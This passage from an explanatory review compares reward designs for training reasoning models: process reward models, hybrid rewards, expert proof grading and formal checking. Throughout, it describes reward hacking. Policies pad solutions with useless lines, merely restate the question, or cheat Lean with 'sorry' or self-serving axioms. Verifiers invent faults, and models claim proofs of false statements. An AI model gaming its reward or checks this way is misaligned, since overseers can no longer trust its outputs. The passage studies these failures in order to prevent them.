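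The birthday greetings are therefore evidence against the PRM, not against expert judgement, since any mathematician would reject "Happy Birthday" as a solution. Some of the PRM's errors may come from its labels, as *DeepSeekMath* cites an estimate that about 20 per cent of the labels in PRM800K are wrong. But better labels on serious attempts would not have taught the PRM to reject a greeting.

Padding, by contrast, results from the reward formula. An expert asked only whether each line is correct would approve a restatement of the question, so summing even perfect expert ratings would reward padding. Gao and colleagues kept the same labels and raised accuracy from 11.2 to 30.7 per cent by rewarding differences between ratings instead of their sum.

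The instructions given to experts also matter. How neutral steps were counted hardly affected Lightman and colleagues' results when selecting among solutions, but in training with summed step scores, counting neutral steps as good would reward the policy for writing them.

Scale is also a problem, and better instructions can't solve it. R1-Zero's training produced about 5.3 million solutions. PRM800K covers 75,000, as many as R1-Zero produced in its first 147 training steps. At that scale, expert ratings can reach the policy only through a model trained to imitate them, so reward hacking is a real drawback of using them, even though the experts are not at fault. Developers could periodically have experts label a sample of the policy's new solutions and retrain the PRM on those labels, as *DeepSeekMath* did with automatic labels. A fair test of expert ratings would compare this method with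 answer checks over a long training run.

Experts also face the difficulty DeepSeek had with judging intermediate steps. During training, R1-Zero began to write "wait" and go back over its own work. Under Uesato and colleagues' labelling convention, a solution that makes a mistake and then corrects it would still get bad marks for every step from the mistake onward. Scoring a solution by its worst step has a similar effect, since one corrected mistake sets the score for the whole solution. A policy trained this way could learn to avoid ideas that might turn out to be wrong. Experts could instead ignore mistakes that are later corrected, but they would then have to read the whole solution before rating any step.

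## Hybrid rewards and how they set the weights

Cheng and colleagues got their best results by combining PRM scores with answer checks on a tenth of the problems. A hybrid like this needs a rule for when the two signals disagree. Developers have tried adding the two together, using step scores only when the answer check gives no signal, and using step scores only to choose which solutions the policy trains on.

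In a made-up example, four solutions to one problem receive step scores from a PRM. W and X have the right answer and average step scores of 0.3 and 0.5, while Y and Z have a wrong answer and scores of 0.9 and 0.7. Real PRMs also give high scores to wrong solutions. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) describes a case in which a model had to maximise an expression in four variables. The model wrongly assumed that all four were equal at the maximum, but the rest of its argument was tidy and the PRM gave it 0.736.

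### Adding the two signals

The simplest hybrid is

reward = outcome + w × step score

where w is the weight. The table uses w = 2. Its last two columns show the effect of centring, which means subtracting a group's average step score before adding.

| Solution | Answer | Step score | Sum | GRPO advantage of the sum | Wrong solutions centred | Both groups centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | right | 0.3 | 1.6 | −0.45 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
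| X | right | 0.5 | 2.0 | +1.34 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Y | wrong | 0.9 | 1.8 | +0.45 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Z | wrong | 0.7 | 1.4 | −1.34 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Simply adding the rewards scores Y, a wrong solution, above W, a right one, so training makes Y more likely and W less likely. Any weight below 1.67 would keep these four solutions in the right order, and if step scores lie between 0 and 1, a weight below 1 will always do so.

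A hybrid reward can lower accuracy even when it always scores right solutions above wrong ones. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, tested such a reward by adding step ratings to outcome rewards of +1 and −1 with a weight of 0.8. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 47.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 49.9 per cent under GRPO with answer checks alone. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached 15.7 per cent, compared with 23.6 per cent. The Qwen model had learned to write long, repetitive solutions.

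Averaging the step scores, as Ye and colleagues did, still rewards padding a bad solution. The ten useless lines from the earlier padding example would raise attempt B's average from 0.31 to 0.78.

A smaller weight doesn't always reduce the PRM's influence either. If all the solutions in a group are wrong, their rewards differ only in the step score multiplied by the weight, w. GRPO's normalisation then cancels w, so a weight of 0.01 gives the same advantages as a weight of 2. Such groups are common. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) sampled eight solutions per problem from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and all eight were wrong on 46 per cent of MATH training problems. After one pass of GRPO training, the figure was still 40 per cent.

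### Centring the scores of wrong solutions

Rezaei Ravari and colleagues call their method PROGRS. It centres the step scores of wrong solutions within each group and leaves those of right solutions alone:

advantage = outcome advantage + λ × (step score − average step score of the wrong solutions), if the answer is wrong

advantage = outcome advantage + λ × step score, if the answer is right

Here λ is the weight. The wrong solutions get no bonus on average, but the PRM can still rank them. The table above adds the centred scores to a raw outcome of 1 or 0. PROGRS adds them to GRPO's outcome advantage, which is +1 or −1 here, so W to Z get 1.6, 2.0, −0.8 and −1.2. In preliminary experiments, performance dropped when the team also centred the right solutions' scores.

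PROGRS also penalizes solutions whose step scores fluctuate, taking the steps three at a time. For example, three steps scored 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 average 0.7, but the penalty reduces this to 0.47.

The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the hardest MATH problems. The baseline was DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with answer checks alone. The PRM was a recalibrated version of Qwen's released 7-billion-parameter model, so no human step labels were involved. The averages below are over six mathematics tests:

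| Training | Solutions per problem | Average | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check | 8 | 30.7% | 68.4% |
| Answer check | 16 | 31.5% | 69.7% |
| PROGRS | 8 | 35.6% | 74.9% |
| PROGRS without centring | 8 | 32.2% | 67.8% |
| PROGRS without the fluctuation penalty | 8 | 32.5% | 71.8% |

Without centring, most of the gain disappears, and the policy does slightly worse on MATH-500 than with answer checks alone. But the fluctuation penalty matters nearly as much to the average, which the theory behind centring doesn't predict.

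PROGRS no longer had an advantage with a 7-billion-parameter policy. It averaged 42.1 per cent over the same six tests, and one of the answer-check runs averaged 42.6. PROGRS was 4 points ahead on MATH-500 and 9 points behind on the AMC competition problems.

Centring seems to change the average update, although Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that it only makes the update less noisy. The identity they rely on holds for an average over all solutions, but PROGRS centres only the wrong ones. Subtracting their mean score makes wrong answers less likely as a class, much as a larger weight on the answer check would. In the example, the average gap between right and wrong solutions grows from 0.2 to 1.8. The team didn't vary λ, so a plain sum with a smaller weight on the PRM might have achieved part of the same gain.

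### Using step scores only when every answer is wrong

VeriGate never combines the two signals within a group. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, it uses only GRPO's outcome advantage, so W to Z get +1, +1, −1 and −1. If every answer is wrong, each step gets the sum of the PRM scores from that step to the end, normalised across the group. If every answer is right, the group gives no signal, as in GRPO.

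Agrawal and colleagues trained Qwen models on MATH, mainly with Qwen's PRM. Their ablations for the 1.5-billion-parameter model give these averages over six tests:

| Reward | Average |
|---|---|
| GRPO, answer check | 24.8% |
| Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO, answer check | 26.6% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |
| VeriGate, each step's own score instead of the sum | 25.3% |
| VeriGate without the gate (PRM only) | 21.7% |
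| Product of the step scores, no gate | 10.0% |
| Product of the step scores, with the gate | 26.7% |

The gate has by far the largest effect. Adding it brings even the crude product of step scores, which performs very poorly on its own, to within about a point of VeriGate.

The paper's headline gains of 20 and 12 per cent are averages of relative improvements. In percentage points, VeriGate beat GRPO by only 3.0 with the smaller model and 1.6 with a 7-billion-parameter one. More than two-thirds of the smaller model's gain comes from AMC. Dr. GRPO, which uses no step scores, gained 1.8 points over GRPO with the smaller model.

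VeriGate may still reward padding, because it sums step scores. Agrawal and colleagues prove that a policy gains nothing by shifting or rescaling all the totals in a group alike, but this proof does not cover padding, which changes only one solution's totals. The gate limits this risk by removing the PRM's influence on a problem as soon as one attempt succeeds. The runs used small batches and lasted only 800 to 900 training steps, so they provide little evidence about whether the policy would eventually exploit the PRM.

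A check with a second PRM found less exploitation by VeriGate than by a policy trained on the product of step scores. Solutions from the policy trained on the product scored 0.51 with Qwen's PRM, which had supplied the reward, but 0.03 with Math-Shepherd's. VeriGate's solutions scored 0.20 and 0.14 respectively. Both policies got fewer than 2 per cent of the answers right in this test, so VeriGate's higher score with the second PRM did not come with more solved problems.

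### Filtering the training samples

Ye and colleagues' own method, PROF, uses the PRM only to choose which solutions to train on. The policy generates eight solutions per problem, and PROF keeps four, two right and two wrong if possible. It keeps the right solutions with the highest average step scores. For the wrong solutions, PROF-BOTH keeps those with the lowest scores, while PROF-POS picks at random. GRPO then trains the policy on these four solutions, with a reward based only on answer checks.

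If PROF-BOTH had to keep two of the four example solutions, it would keep X and Z, with advantages of +1 and −1. It would discard W and Y, where the PRM and the answer check disagree most. The PRM may be wrong about both, but its mistake would then only remove two samples instead of training the model in the wrong direction.

The team trained on problems from a collection of about 860,000 and report these averages over five tests:

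| Policy | GRPO | Adding, w = 0.8 | PROF-POS | PROF-BOTH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

PROF-BOTH did worse than GRPO on the Llama model, probably because the PRM was trained on solutions by Qwen models. Applying the filter only to correct solutions was safer there. PROF also samples twice as many solutions as the GRPO baseline, though Ye and colleagues report that it still scored almost two points higher when the estimated compute was equal.

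Random filtering did only slightly better than GRPO, so the PRM's scores contribute. Their quality mattered surprisingly little, since the 7-billion-parameter policy still averaged 50.5 to 51.0 per cent with a weaker PRM of 1.5 billion parameters.

PROF is one of the few hybrids whose developers checked the reasoning as well as the answers. Claude, Anthropic's model, judged that 26 per cent of the untrained 7-billion-parameter model's right answers rested on flawed reasoning. Discarding the half of the right solutions with the lowest scores removed 66 per cent of the flawed ones, compared with 50 per cent if half had been discarded at random. The filter is therefore useful but not very accurate, and about 18 per cent of the solutions it keeps are still flawed.

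Claude found flaws in 8 per cent of correct answers from the model trained with GRPO and 6 per cent from the one trained with PROF. Answer checks alone may have produced most of the improvement, although the first figure comes from a different set of problems. Claude was told to count skipped steps as flaws, and the PROF model writes more steps, so PROF's two-point advantage may partly reflect more detailed writing. No person checked Claude's verdicts.

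### Rewarding progress towards success

Adding can work when the step score measures a change. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, reward each step with

(the policy's chance of success after the step) + α × (the prover's chance after the step − the prover's chance before it)

The second term is the step's advantage under the *prover*, a second policy that tries to finish the solution, and α is the weight.

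Suppose the scores of W to Z are the prover's chances of success after each solution's first step, and that its chance at the start was 0.6. The first steps then made progress of −0.3, −0.1, +0.3 and +0.1. Y's first step gets a bonus even though Y ends in a wrong answer, so the policy becomes more likely to try that opening again. But Y's later steps take the prover's chance from 0.9 to 0, so its total progress is −0.6. Z's total is also −0.6, while W and X each total +0.4, so no positive weight on progress can put a wrong solution's total reward above a right one's.

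This is the telescoping of potential-based rewards, except that the method credits each step only with its own progress, not that of later steps. If it also counted later progress, the prover's contribution would, on average, amount to a larger outcome reward, and the policy would learn nothing new from it.

The prover can't be the policy itself, since the usual algorithms already compute the policy's own advantages from outcomes. It also can't be too strong. Suppose the policy succeeds 50 per cent of the time after one step and 20 per cent after another. A prover that makes four attempts and keeps a correct one succeeds 94 and 59 per cent of the time, so the gap grows from 30 points to 35. With 32 attempts it nearly always succeeds after either step, and the gap nearly disappears.

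Setlur and colleagues trained Google's Gemma models on MATH. They labelled over 300,000 partial solutions per model by sampling 20 continuations of each, again without human labels, and trained a scorer to predict the chances of success. After reinforcement learning, models with 2 and 9 billion parameters scored over seven points higher than with outcome rewards alone, and the smaller one needed about a sixth as much training to match the accuracy that outcome rewards alone gave. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both policies, even though both soon surpassed it.

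When the team instead rewarded each step by a strong prover's chance of success after it, without subtracting the chance before it, the policy learned only to rephrase the question. A strong prover succeeds as easily from a restatement as from a useful step, so every restatement earned a high score.

The team argues that step rewards should not measure correctness, since a policy may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach an answer. Progress rewards therefore give no reason to expect sounder reasoning, and the experiments evaluated only the answers.

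### Learning step rewards from answers alone

PRIME (Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards, 2025) needs neither step labels nor extra continuations. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how it works. A second language model learns to predict whether each solution is right, and its prediction depends on

log(π_φ(solution) / π_ref(solution))

where π_φ is the probability that this second model gives the solution and π_ref is the probability under a fixed reference model. As in PRL, the logarithm splits into one term per token, and these terms serve as the process reward. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) set out the underlying result, that a model trained this way on outcomes learns a PRM without extra work.

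PRIME updates the second model on the policy's latest solutions throughout training. If that model had rated Y as highly as the PRM did in the example, Y's wrong answer would have counted against the rating in the same round, a correction that a fixed PRM never gets.

The advantage is then the outcome reward minus the average outcome of the other solutions in the group, plus the process rewards. For W, the other three outcomes average 1/3, so the outcome part is +0.67. For Y, it is −0.67.

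PRIME uses no expert ratings, so its success is little evidence about whether they help. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* reports that adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the training data brought no further improvement. This is also little evidence about expert ratings, because those labels came from rollouts and mostly repeated information that the outcomes already contained. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists several more methods that infer step rewards from outcomes, from a model's evaluation of itself or from consistency between attempts.

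### Training judges on experts' reasons

One hybrid reward does use human judgement, but to train models that judge responses. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to read two responses to a request, list reasons, and pick the better response. The outcome reward depends on whether the pick matches a human expert's, and the process reward depends on whether the reasons match those the expert gave.

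The expert reasons come from HelpSteer3, a dataset of preferences on general conversation, code, science and multilingual tasks. GPT-5 split each expert's explanation into separate points, and another model matched the judge's reasons to them one to one. The reward is

(1 if the pick is right, otherwise 0) × average precision

Average precision is higher when the judge finds more of the expert's points and lists them early. Suppose the expert made four points. A judge whose first, second and fourth reasons match those points gets (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4)/4 = 0.69. If the second, third and fifth match instead, it gets (1/2 + 2/3 + 3/5)/4 = 0.44.

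Multiplying the step score by the outcome reward removes the need for a weight. The four example solutions would get 0.3, 0.5, 0 and 0, so a wrong answer could never score higher than a right one, whatever its step score. But a group with only wrong answers gives no signal, and VeriGate uses its PRM in those groups.

In one test case, the request was for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both picked the response that the expert preferred. The expert had noted that the other response omitted the product's name and broke the length limit, and o3 found both faults. o3-mini matched none of the expert's four points, and instead praised the preferred response's emoji and the label saying it was under 100 characters. Across the test, the two models picked the right response about equally often, but o3-mini matched almost 50 per cent fewer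 of the experts' reasons. The best of the 19 models tested matched only about 40 per cent of the reasons.

Compared with training on picks alone, the combined reward raised the judge's accuracy by 3 points on RM-Bench and 7 points on JudgeBench, both tests of judges. The judge also matched 37 per cent of the expert reasons, up from 25 per cent. When Wang and colleagues used the judge to train a policy, the policy's creative writing score improved by 7 per cent.

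So experts' reasons can add something to their verdicts. They are more likely to help when the task is to judge between two responses, because a guess is right half the time and a correct pick is therefore weak evidence of sound reasoning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compared this task with mathematics and found that judges often picked the right response with a flawed critique, while right answers to MATH problems rarely came with invalid reasoning. The MATH result is hard to reconcile with the 26 per cent that Claude found for PROF, though differences in the models and in the strictness of the checks probably explain much of the gap.

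Matching an expert's list is also an imperfect measure of correctness, because a judge that notices a real fault the expert missed gets no credit for it and its precision falls. Experts sometimes disagree about the list too. For a second test, on creative writing, three annotators labelled each of 350 examples, and the team kept only the 207 on which they agreed.

### What happens when the weight changes

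Few of these studies varied the weight systematically. The available results are:

| Study | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Setlur and colleagues, reinforcement learning | Weight on progress | Most values from 0.5 to 6 beat outcomes alone; best at 5 (2B model) and 3 (9B model) |
| Setlur and colleagues, search at test time | Weight on progress, from 0 to 1 | Values from 0.2 to 0.6 helped; best at 0.5 (2B and 9B) and 0.2 (27B) |
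| Agrawal and colleagues | Weight on the answer check, from 0 to 1, without the gate | No consistent improvement, and sometimes worse |
| Ye and colleagues | 4 to 16 solutions sampled, 4 kept | Accuracy rose, then fell |
| Cheng and colleagues | PRM weight doubled | Training collapsed |

In PROF, the number of solutions sampled acts as a weight, since choosing 4 from 16 gives the process reward model (PRM) more influence than choosing 4 from 8. Accuracy fell sooner when the PRM filtered both right and wrong solutions than when it filtered only the right ones.

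Agrawal and colleagues treat the result of an unfair test as evidence that a gate is better than any fixed weight. They added the outcome reward at every step. If the method then sums rewards over the remaining steps, a correct solution with 14 steps receives 14 times the outcome reward, so a higher weight on correctness also rewards length.

The weights can't be compared between studies, because they multiply scores with different spreads. A weight of 5 on progress may have less influence than 0.8 on a PRM score if most steps barely change the chance of success. It is more useful to multiply the weight by the standard deviation of the step scores and compare the result with the standard deviation of the outcomes. For W to Z these are 2 × 0.22 ≈ 0.45 and 0.50, so the PRM has nearly as much influence as the answer check.

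The spread should also be measured within problems. In PROGRS, centring the PRM's scores for wrong solutions within each problem removed three-quarters of their variance, which suggests that the scores depended more on the problem than on which wrong solution the policy had written.

The ablations agree that a PRM's effect on the ranking of right and wrong answers must be limited. PRM scores lowered accuracy in PROF's additive baseline, in VeriGate without the gate, and on MATH-500 in PROGRS without centring. Only the progress reward can take a large weight, and its form already prevents a wrong solution from earning more in total than a right one.

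The size of the gains from hybrids is less certain. Apart from the progress reward, the gains in mathematics range from zero to about five points, on policies of at most 7 billion parameters. Each team tested the method it had invented, using its own baseline and training problems. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues compared PROGRS with PROF and PRL by copying the other teams' published scores, and they describe the comparison as indicative only. PROGRS was ahead on four of five tests, but PROF was ahead by about eight points on the fifth.

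These weights also don't directly show how much an expert's ratings should count. A limit that suits an automatic PRM may be too strict for an expert who makes fewer mistakes. No team varied the weight on human step labels while holding the rest of the method fixed. Setlur and colleagues chose α by trying values on held-out problems with known answers. A developer who wanted to set an expert's weight the same way would need tasks with known results.

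## Expert grading of proofs by models trained on final answers

Most teams tested their hybrid rewards by counting right answers, which doesn't work for proofs because the argument itself has to be checked. In 2025, researchers from ETH Zurich and INSAIT, an institute in Sofia, ran two audits in which former olympiad contestants read complete solutions by reasoning models. They found that models with good scores on answer-only tests often couldn't write a valid proof. Models have since become much better at writing proofs, and DeepSeek has published a training method that uses experts' scores for whole proofs.

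### An olympiad graded by hand

The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) has six problems that require proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had each of eleven reasoning models attempt every 2025 problem four times. The four graders had all been on a national team for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the last stage of selection for one.

Two graders independently marked each problem out of 7, giving partial credit for significant progress. The USAMO doesn't publish a marking scheme, so the team wrote one for each problem from solutions on a mathematics forum, after checking that the solutions were correct. The graders saw only what each model submitted, not its private reasoning. The table compares some of their scores, out of 42, with the scores that two OpenAI models gave the same solutions:

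| Model | Human graders | o4-mini as grader | o3-mini as grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 12.6 | 12.0 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 13.8 | 19.6 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 13.2 | 20.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, original version | 2.0 | 6.4 | 19.3 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 11.1 | 19.5 |

The seven weakest models all scored below 5 per cent, and only one of their 168 solutions got full marks. The most common fault was bad logic, and some solutions skipped essential steps as trivial. Nearly every solution was presented as complete. The model graders gave credit for many of these faulty arguments, and o4-mini also favoured solutions by OpenAI models.

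Some of the faults look like side effects of answer checks. Developers usually train models to put the final answer in a box, where a program can find it. One problem was to find all the values of k that make an expression an integer. QwQ, a model from Alibaba's Qwen team, worked out that every even number qualifies, then put only "2" in the box. In other solutions, models tested a few small cases and asserted that the pattern continued. An answer check rewards that shortcut whenever the pattern holds.

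The low scores alone don't show that outcome rewards caused them, because USAMO problems are harder than those in most answer-only contests. The rewards used to train closed models such as o3 also aren't public.

### Right answers without valid proofs

The second audit compared answers and proofs on the same problems. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) took 112 problems with checkable answers, kept only solutions with the right answer, and had people judge the reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had similar final-answer accuracy. Requiring a valid proof as well lowered Gemini's score by 8 per cent and o3's by almost 30 per cent, to 59.5 per cent. A reward based on the answer alone would have been about the same for both models.

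Part of this gap may come from how the models write. Uesato and colleagues counted wrong steps when they measured trace error on grade-school problems, but these judges could also reject a proof for leaving out a necessary argument. A model might have found that argument in its private reasoning and omitted it from the solution. Checking only the final answer gives the model no reason to include it.

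The full corpus contains 5,062 proofs by six models, covering 1,010 problems. Thirteen judges with olympiad experience marked each proof correct or incorrect and explained why, following guidelines on how much a correct proof may omit. They had official solutions when available. After the first several hundred proofs, they also had lists of possible faults written by o4-mini. The lists didn't noticeably change how often the judges agreed with o4-mini's verdicts.

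Two judges read about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4 per cent of them. The judges accepted 43 per cent of all proofs, so they would agree about 51 per cent of the time by chance. That gives a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.80, compared with 0.34 in the DeepMind experiment. But the DeepMind figure covers only solutions with right answers, and judges agree more easily about a proof that fails completely.

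Dekoninck and colleagues estimate that each judge was wrong about 5 per cent of the time, assuming the judges' mistakes are independent. If both tend to miss the same subtle flaws, the true error rate is higher. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, not because the two had different standards. Judges can settle such disagreements by pointing to the error, but experts who disagree about a research plan often can't settle it that way.

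The team also used the human verdicts to train an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO, rewarding it when its verdict matched the human one. Its accuracy in judging other proofs from the corpus rose from 70.7 to 83.8 per cent, compared with 89.3 per cent for GPT-5. In a separate comparison of four models that both wrote and judged proofs, three were least accurate when judging their own proofs. A developer who lets a policy grade itself should therefore expect it to miss some of its own mistakes.

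### Much higher scores in 2026

The 2025 scores are out of date. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the evaluation platform MathArena, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98.2 per cent on the 2026 USAMO. Official graders gave an open DeepSeek model 86 per cent on the 2025 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates. That score would have placed it among the top three human contestants.

HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026) reports that Huawei and Xiaohongshu both announced perfect scores of 42 under official grading at the 2026 IMO. Only seven of the 666 human contestants matched that score. The article also mentions perfect scores for four other models, but Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) notes that AI agents graded those. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) also credits Claude Fable 5 with solving all six problems, under a standard that gives no points if an essential step is unproved.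 Other models audited the proofs, and three former IMO medallists reviewed the audits.

Model graders have improved too. For the 2026 USAMO, MathArena used a jury of three models and took the lowest of their scores, because model graders tend to be generous. People then reviewed every solution and changed few of the grades. Their agreement is weaker evidence of the jury's accuracy than independent grading would have been, because they could read the jury's explanations. On the two geometry problems, they also assumed that the jury had found every fault.

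A model drafted the marking schemes, but experts had to make significant revisions to most of them, and small wording problems later caused many of the disagreements between human and automated grades. Scores also depended on the grader. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave Claude Opus 4.6's solutions 66.1 per cent, but they scored 47.0 per cent after human review.

A smaller check supports using models as graders. In *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026), a panel of IMO medallists independently read 50 proofs and, in 48 cases, agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol on whether the problem was solved.

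However, models still claim to prove false statements. MathArena altered results from recent research papers to make them false, then asked models to prove them. GPT-5.5 scored 71.7 per cent for refusing or pointing out the error, and GPT-5.4 scored 37.7 per cent. Most other models scored below 20 per cent. Contest problems are nearly always true as stated, so a high olympiad score can't be used to rule out this weakness.

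### How DeepSeek turned expert scores into a reward

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write proofs without an answer key or a formal proof checker. They collected 17,503 problems from a mathematics website and had an earlier DeepSeek model write and revise proofs. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample of these proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a generally sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to one with a fatal flaw. Shao and colleagues don't report how many proofs the experts scored.

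A model called the *verifier* learned from these scores by reinforcement learning. It reads a proof, lists any faults and gives a score. Its reward is

1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

provided that the response has the required format. For the verifier, this is an outcome reward, with the expert's score as the answer key. It therefore has the usual weakness: a verifier can give a bad proof the right score after inventing a fault.

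Shao and colleagues dealt with this by having experts rate some of the verifier's analyses too. A second model, the *meta-verifier*, learned to check whether the faults in an analysis are real and justify its score. The verifier's reward is then multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating. Suppose an expert has given a proof 0 because of a fatal gap:

| Verifier's analysis | Score given | Reward for the score | Meta-verifier's rating | Total |
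|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the gap and calls it fatal | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Finds the gap but calls it minor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Invents a different fault | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Finds nothing wrong | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last analysis gets a good rating because the meta-verifier checks only the faults that an analysis names. Faults that the analysis misses have to be penalized through the expert's score. With the meta-verifier's check added, the average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed equally accurate. But those ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it, so some of the improvement may not be real.

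The policy then learned to write proofs, with the verifier supplying the reward. It also had to assess its own proof, and its total reward was

0.76 × (verifier's score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assessment)

The accuracy term compares the policy's own score with the verifier's and includes a check that the faults it names are real. If that check gives full marks, the rewards are:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Policy's own score | Reward |
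|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting a flaw increases a policy's reward only if the verifier has found the flaw. If the verifier wrongly gives a flawed proof a score of 1, a policy that scores its own proof 0 gets a reward of 0.76, while one that claims the proof is correct gets 1.

As the policy improved, it wrote proofs with subtler errors, and the verifier needed new training data. Experts labelled some of these proofs with the help of the verifier's analyses. Shao and colleagues then automated the work:

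1. The verifier analyses each proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a fault, several times over, and a majority decides whether the fault is real.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score pass this check, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault is real, it gets 1. The remaining proofs go to experts or are thrown away.

This procedure replaced the experts completely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say its labels agreed well with expert judgement, but they give no figure.

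Experts also graded the finished model's best proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. These results took a lot of computation. For each problem, the system started with 64 proofs, analysed each one 64 times, and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. Shao and colleagues didn't train a comparable model on answer checks alone, so the results show that the method works but not how much the expert scores contributed.

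Repeated checking helps only if the verifier has some chance of detecting the flaw. If each analysis has a 10 per cent chance of detecting it, 64 independent analyses will almost certainly detect it at least once.

Something similar happened to NVIDIA's system at the 2026 IMO. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) largely copied DeepSeek's reward but left out the self-assessment. Official graders gave the system 30 points, one above the gold-medal threshold, while its own verifiers and a separate jury of models had both estimated about 32. The difference came entirely from two problems on which the official graders gave one point each. Moshkov and colleagues suspect that the models share a blind spot. A two-point error hardly matters in a contest, but a policy trained on grades from models with such a blind spot would learn to exploit it.

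### Rating a finished proof instead of each step

PRM800K's labellers and DeepSeek's experts both judged whether reasoning was sound. The main difference is that the labellers rated individual steps, while the experts gave each finished proof a single score.

This avoids several of the problems with step rewards. The policy can make a mistake in its private reasoning, notice it and start again without losing any reward, because the verifier reads only the submitted proof. Adding true but useless lines doesn't earn a reward for each line. The experts can also penalise a missing step, which step ratings can't do because there is no line to label. ProcessBench, the test of finding the first error, likewise covers mistakes in the written steps but not missing steps.

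The drawback is that the reward doesn't identify which line of the proof lost the point, and Lightman and colleagues' controlled comparison suggests that this information is valuable. DeepSeek's verifier describes the faults it finds, but the policy receives only the score during training. The descriptions are useful when the system revises a proof.

### Formal proof checking

DeepSeek's verifier can be wrong. Formal proofs, written in a language such as Lean, remove most of that risk because a small program called the kernel checks that every inference follows from the rules. A reward of 1 for an accepted proof and 0 otherwise is still an outcome reward, but it depends on whether the proof is sound. Attempt C at the fraction problem reached the right answer through two mistakes, and Lean would reject it at the first mistake.

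Until recently, models were much worse at formal proofs than at ordinary ones. In 2025, the best formal model that Dekoninck and colleagues considered proved less than 19 per cent of PutnamBench, a set of formalised Putnam problems, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote valid ordinary proofs for almost 83 per cent of the PutnamBench problems they tried. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reports formal proofs of all 672 problems in the set. Research mathematics is still much harder to formalise, and a single proof may need thousands of lines of code. In MathArena's test on 41 theorems from recent papers, GPT-5.5 proved 17 per cent.

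A policy could also try to cheat the checker. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, or add an axiom that assumes the conclusion. The grader for *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, rejects both and checks that the submitted theorem matches the reference statement. A second, independent checker must also accept the proof.

Even then, Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose someone formalises the fraction problem using natural numbers. Lean's division then drops the remainder, so 2/5 and 4/5 both become 0. Lean would therefore accept a valid proof that the numerator x = 4 solves the problem, because the formal statement is wrong.

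Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement with the original question. When Google's systems competed on the 2024 IMO problems, experts translated the problems into formal languages by hand (Google DeepMind, 2025). In MathArena, a model translates the problems and an expert checks the translations. In *Magenta* (2026), after Lean has accepted a proof, a judge compares it with the original problem and the informal solution. In *OpenFrontiers*, an accepted proof of the opposite answer triggers a review of the statement. Reading a statement usually takes far less time than reading a proof, so formal checking reduces the experts' work, but they still need to understand the purpose of the question.

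Lean also doesn't check whether a theorem is worth proving. It would accept a proof that 5x = 6x − 14 implies 10x = 12x − 28, and a policy rewarded for each accepted theorem could produce thousands like it. Contest organisers prevent this by choosing the problems. Research mathematicians have to decide for themselves which theorems matter, and may not find out for years whether they chose well.

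## Programming, where tests measure the result

Lean checks that a theorem holds in every case its statement covers, but programmers usually check their code only on chosen inputs. Each unit test compares the code's result with the expected one. In reinforcement learning for programming, the outcome reward is normally 1 if the code passes every test and 0 otherwise. A step can be a line of code, an edit to a file, or one action by an agent, a model that works on a project by searching files, changing them and running commands.

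### Why partial programs are hard to rate

An unfinished program often can't run, so nobody can test it directly. Its lines also depend on each other more than steps in algebra do. Suppose a function has to report whether a whole number n is a perfect square. Python's `isqrt` gives the square root rounded down, and it stops with an error if the number is negative. Here are three made-up versions:

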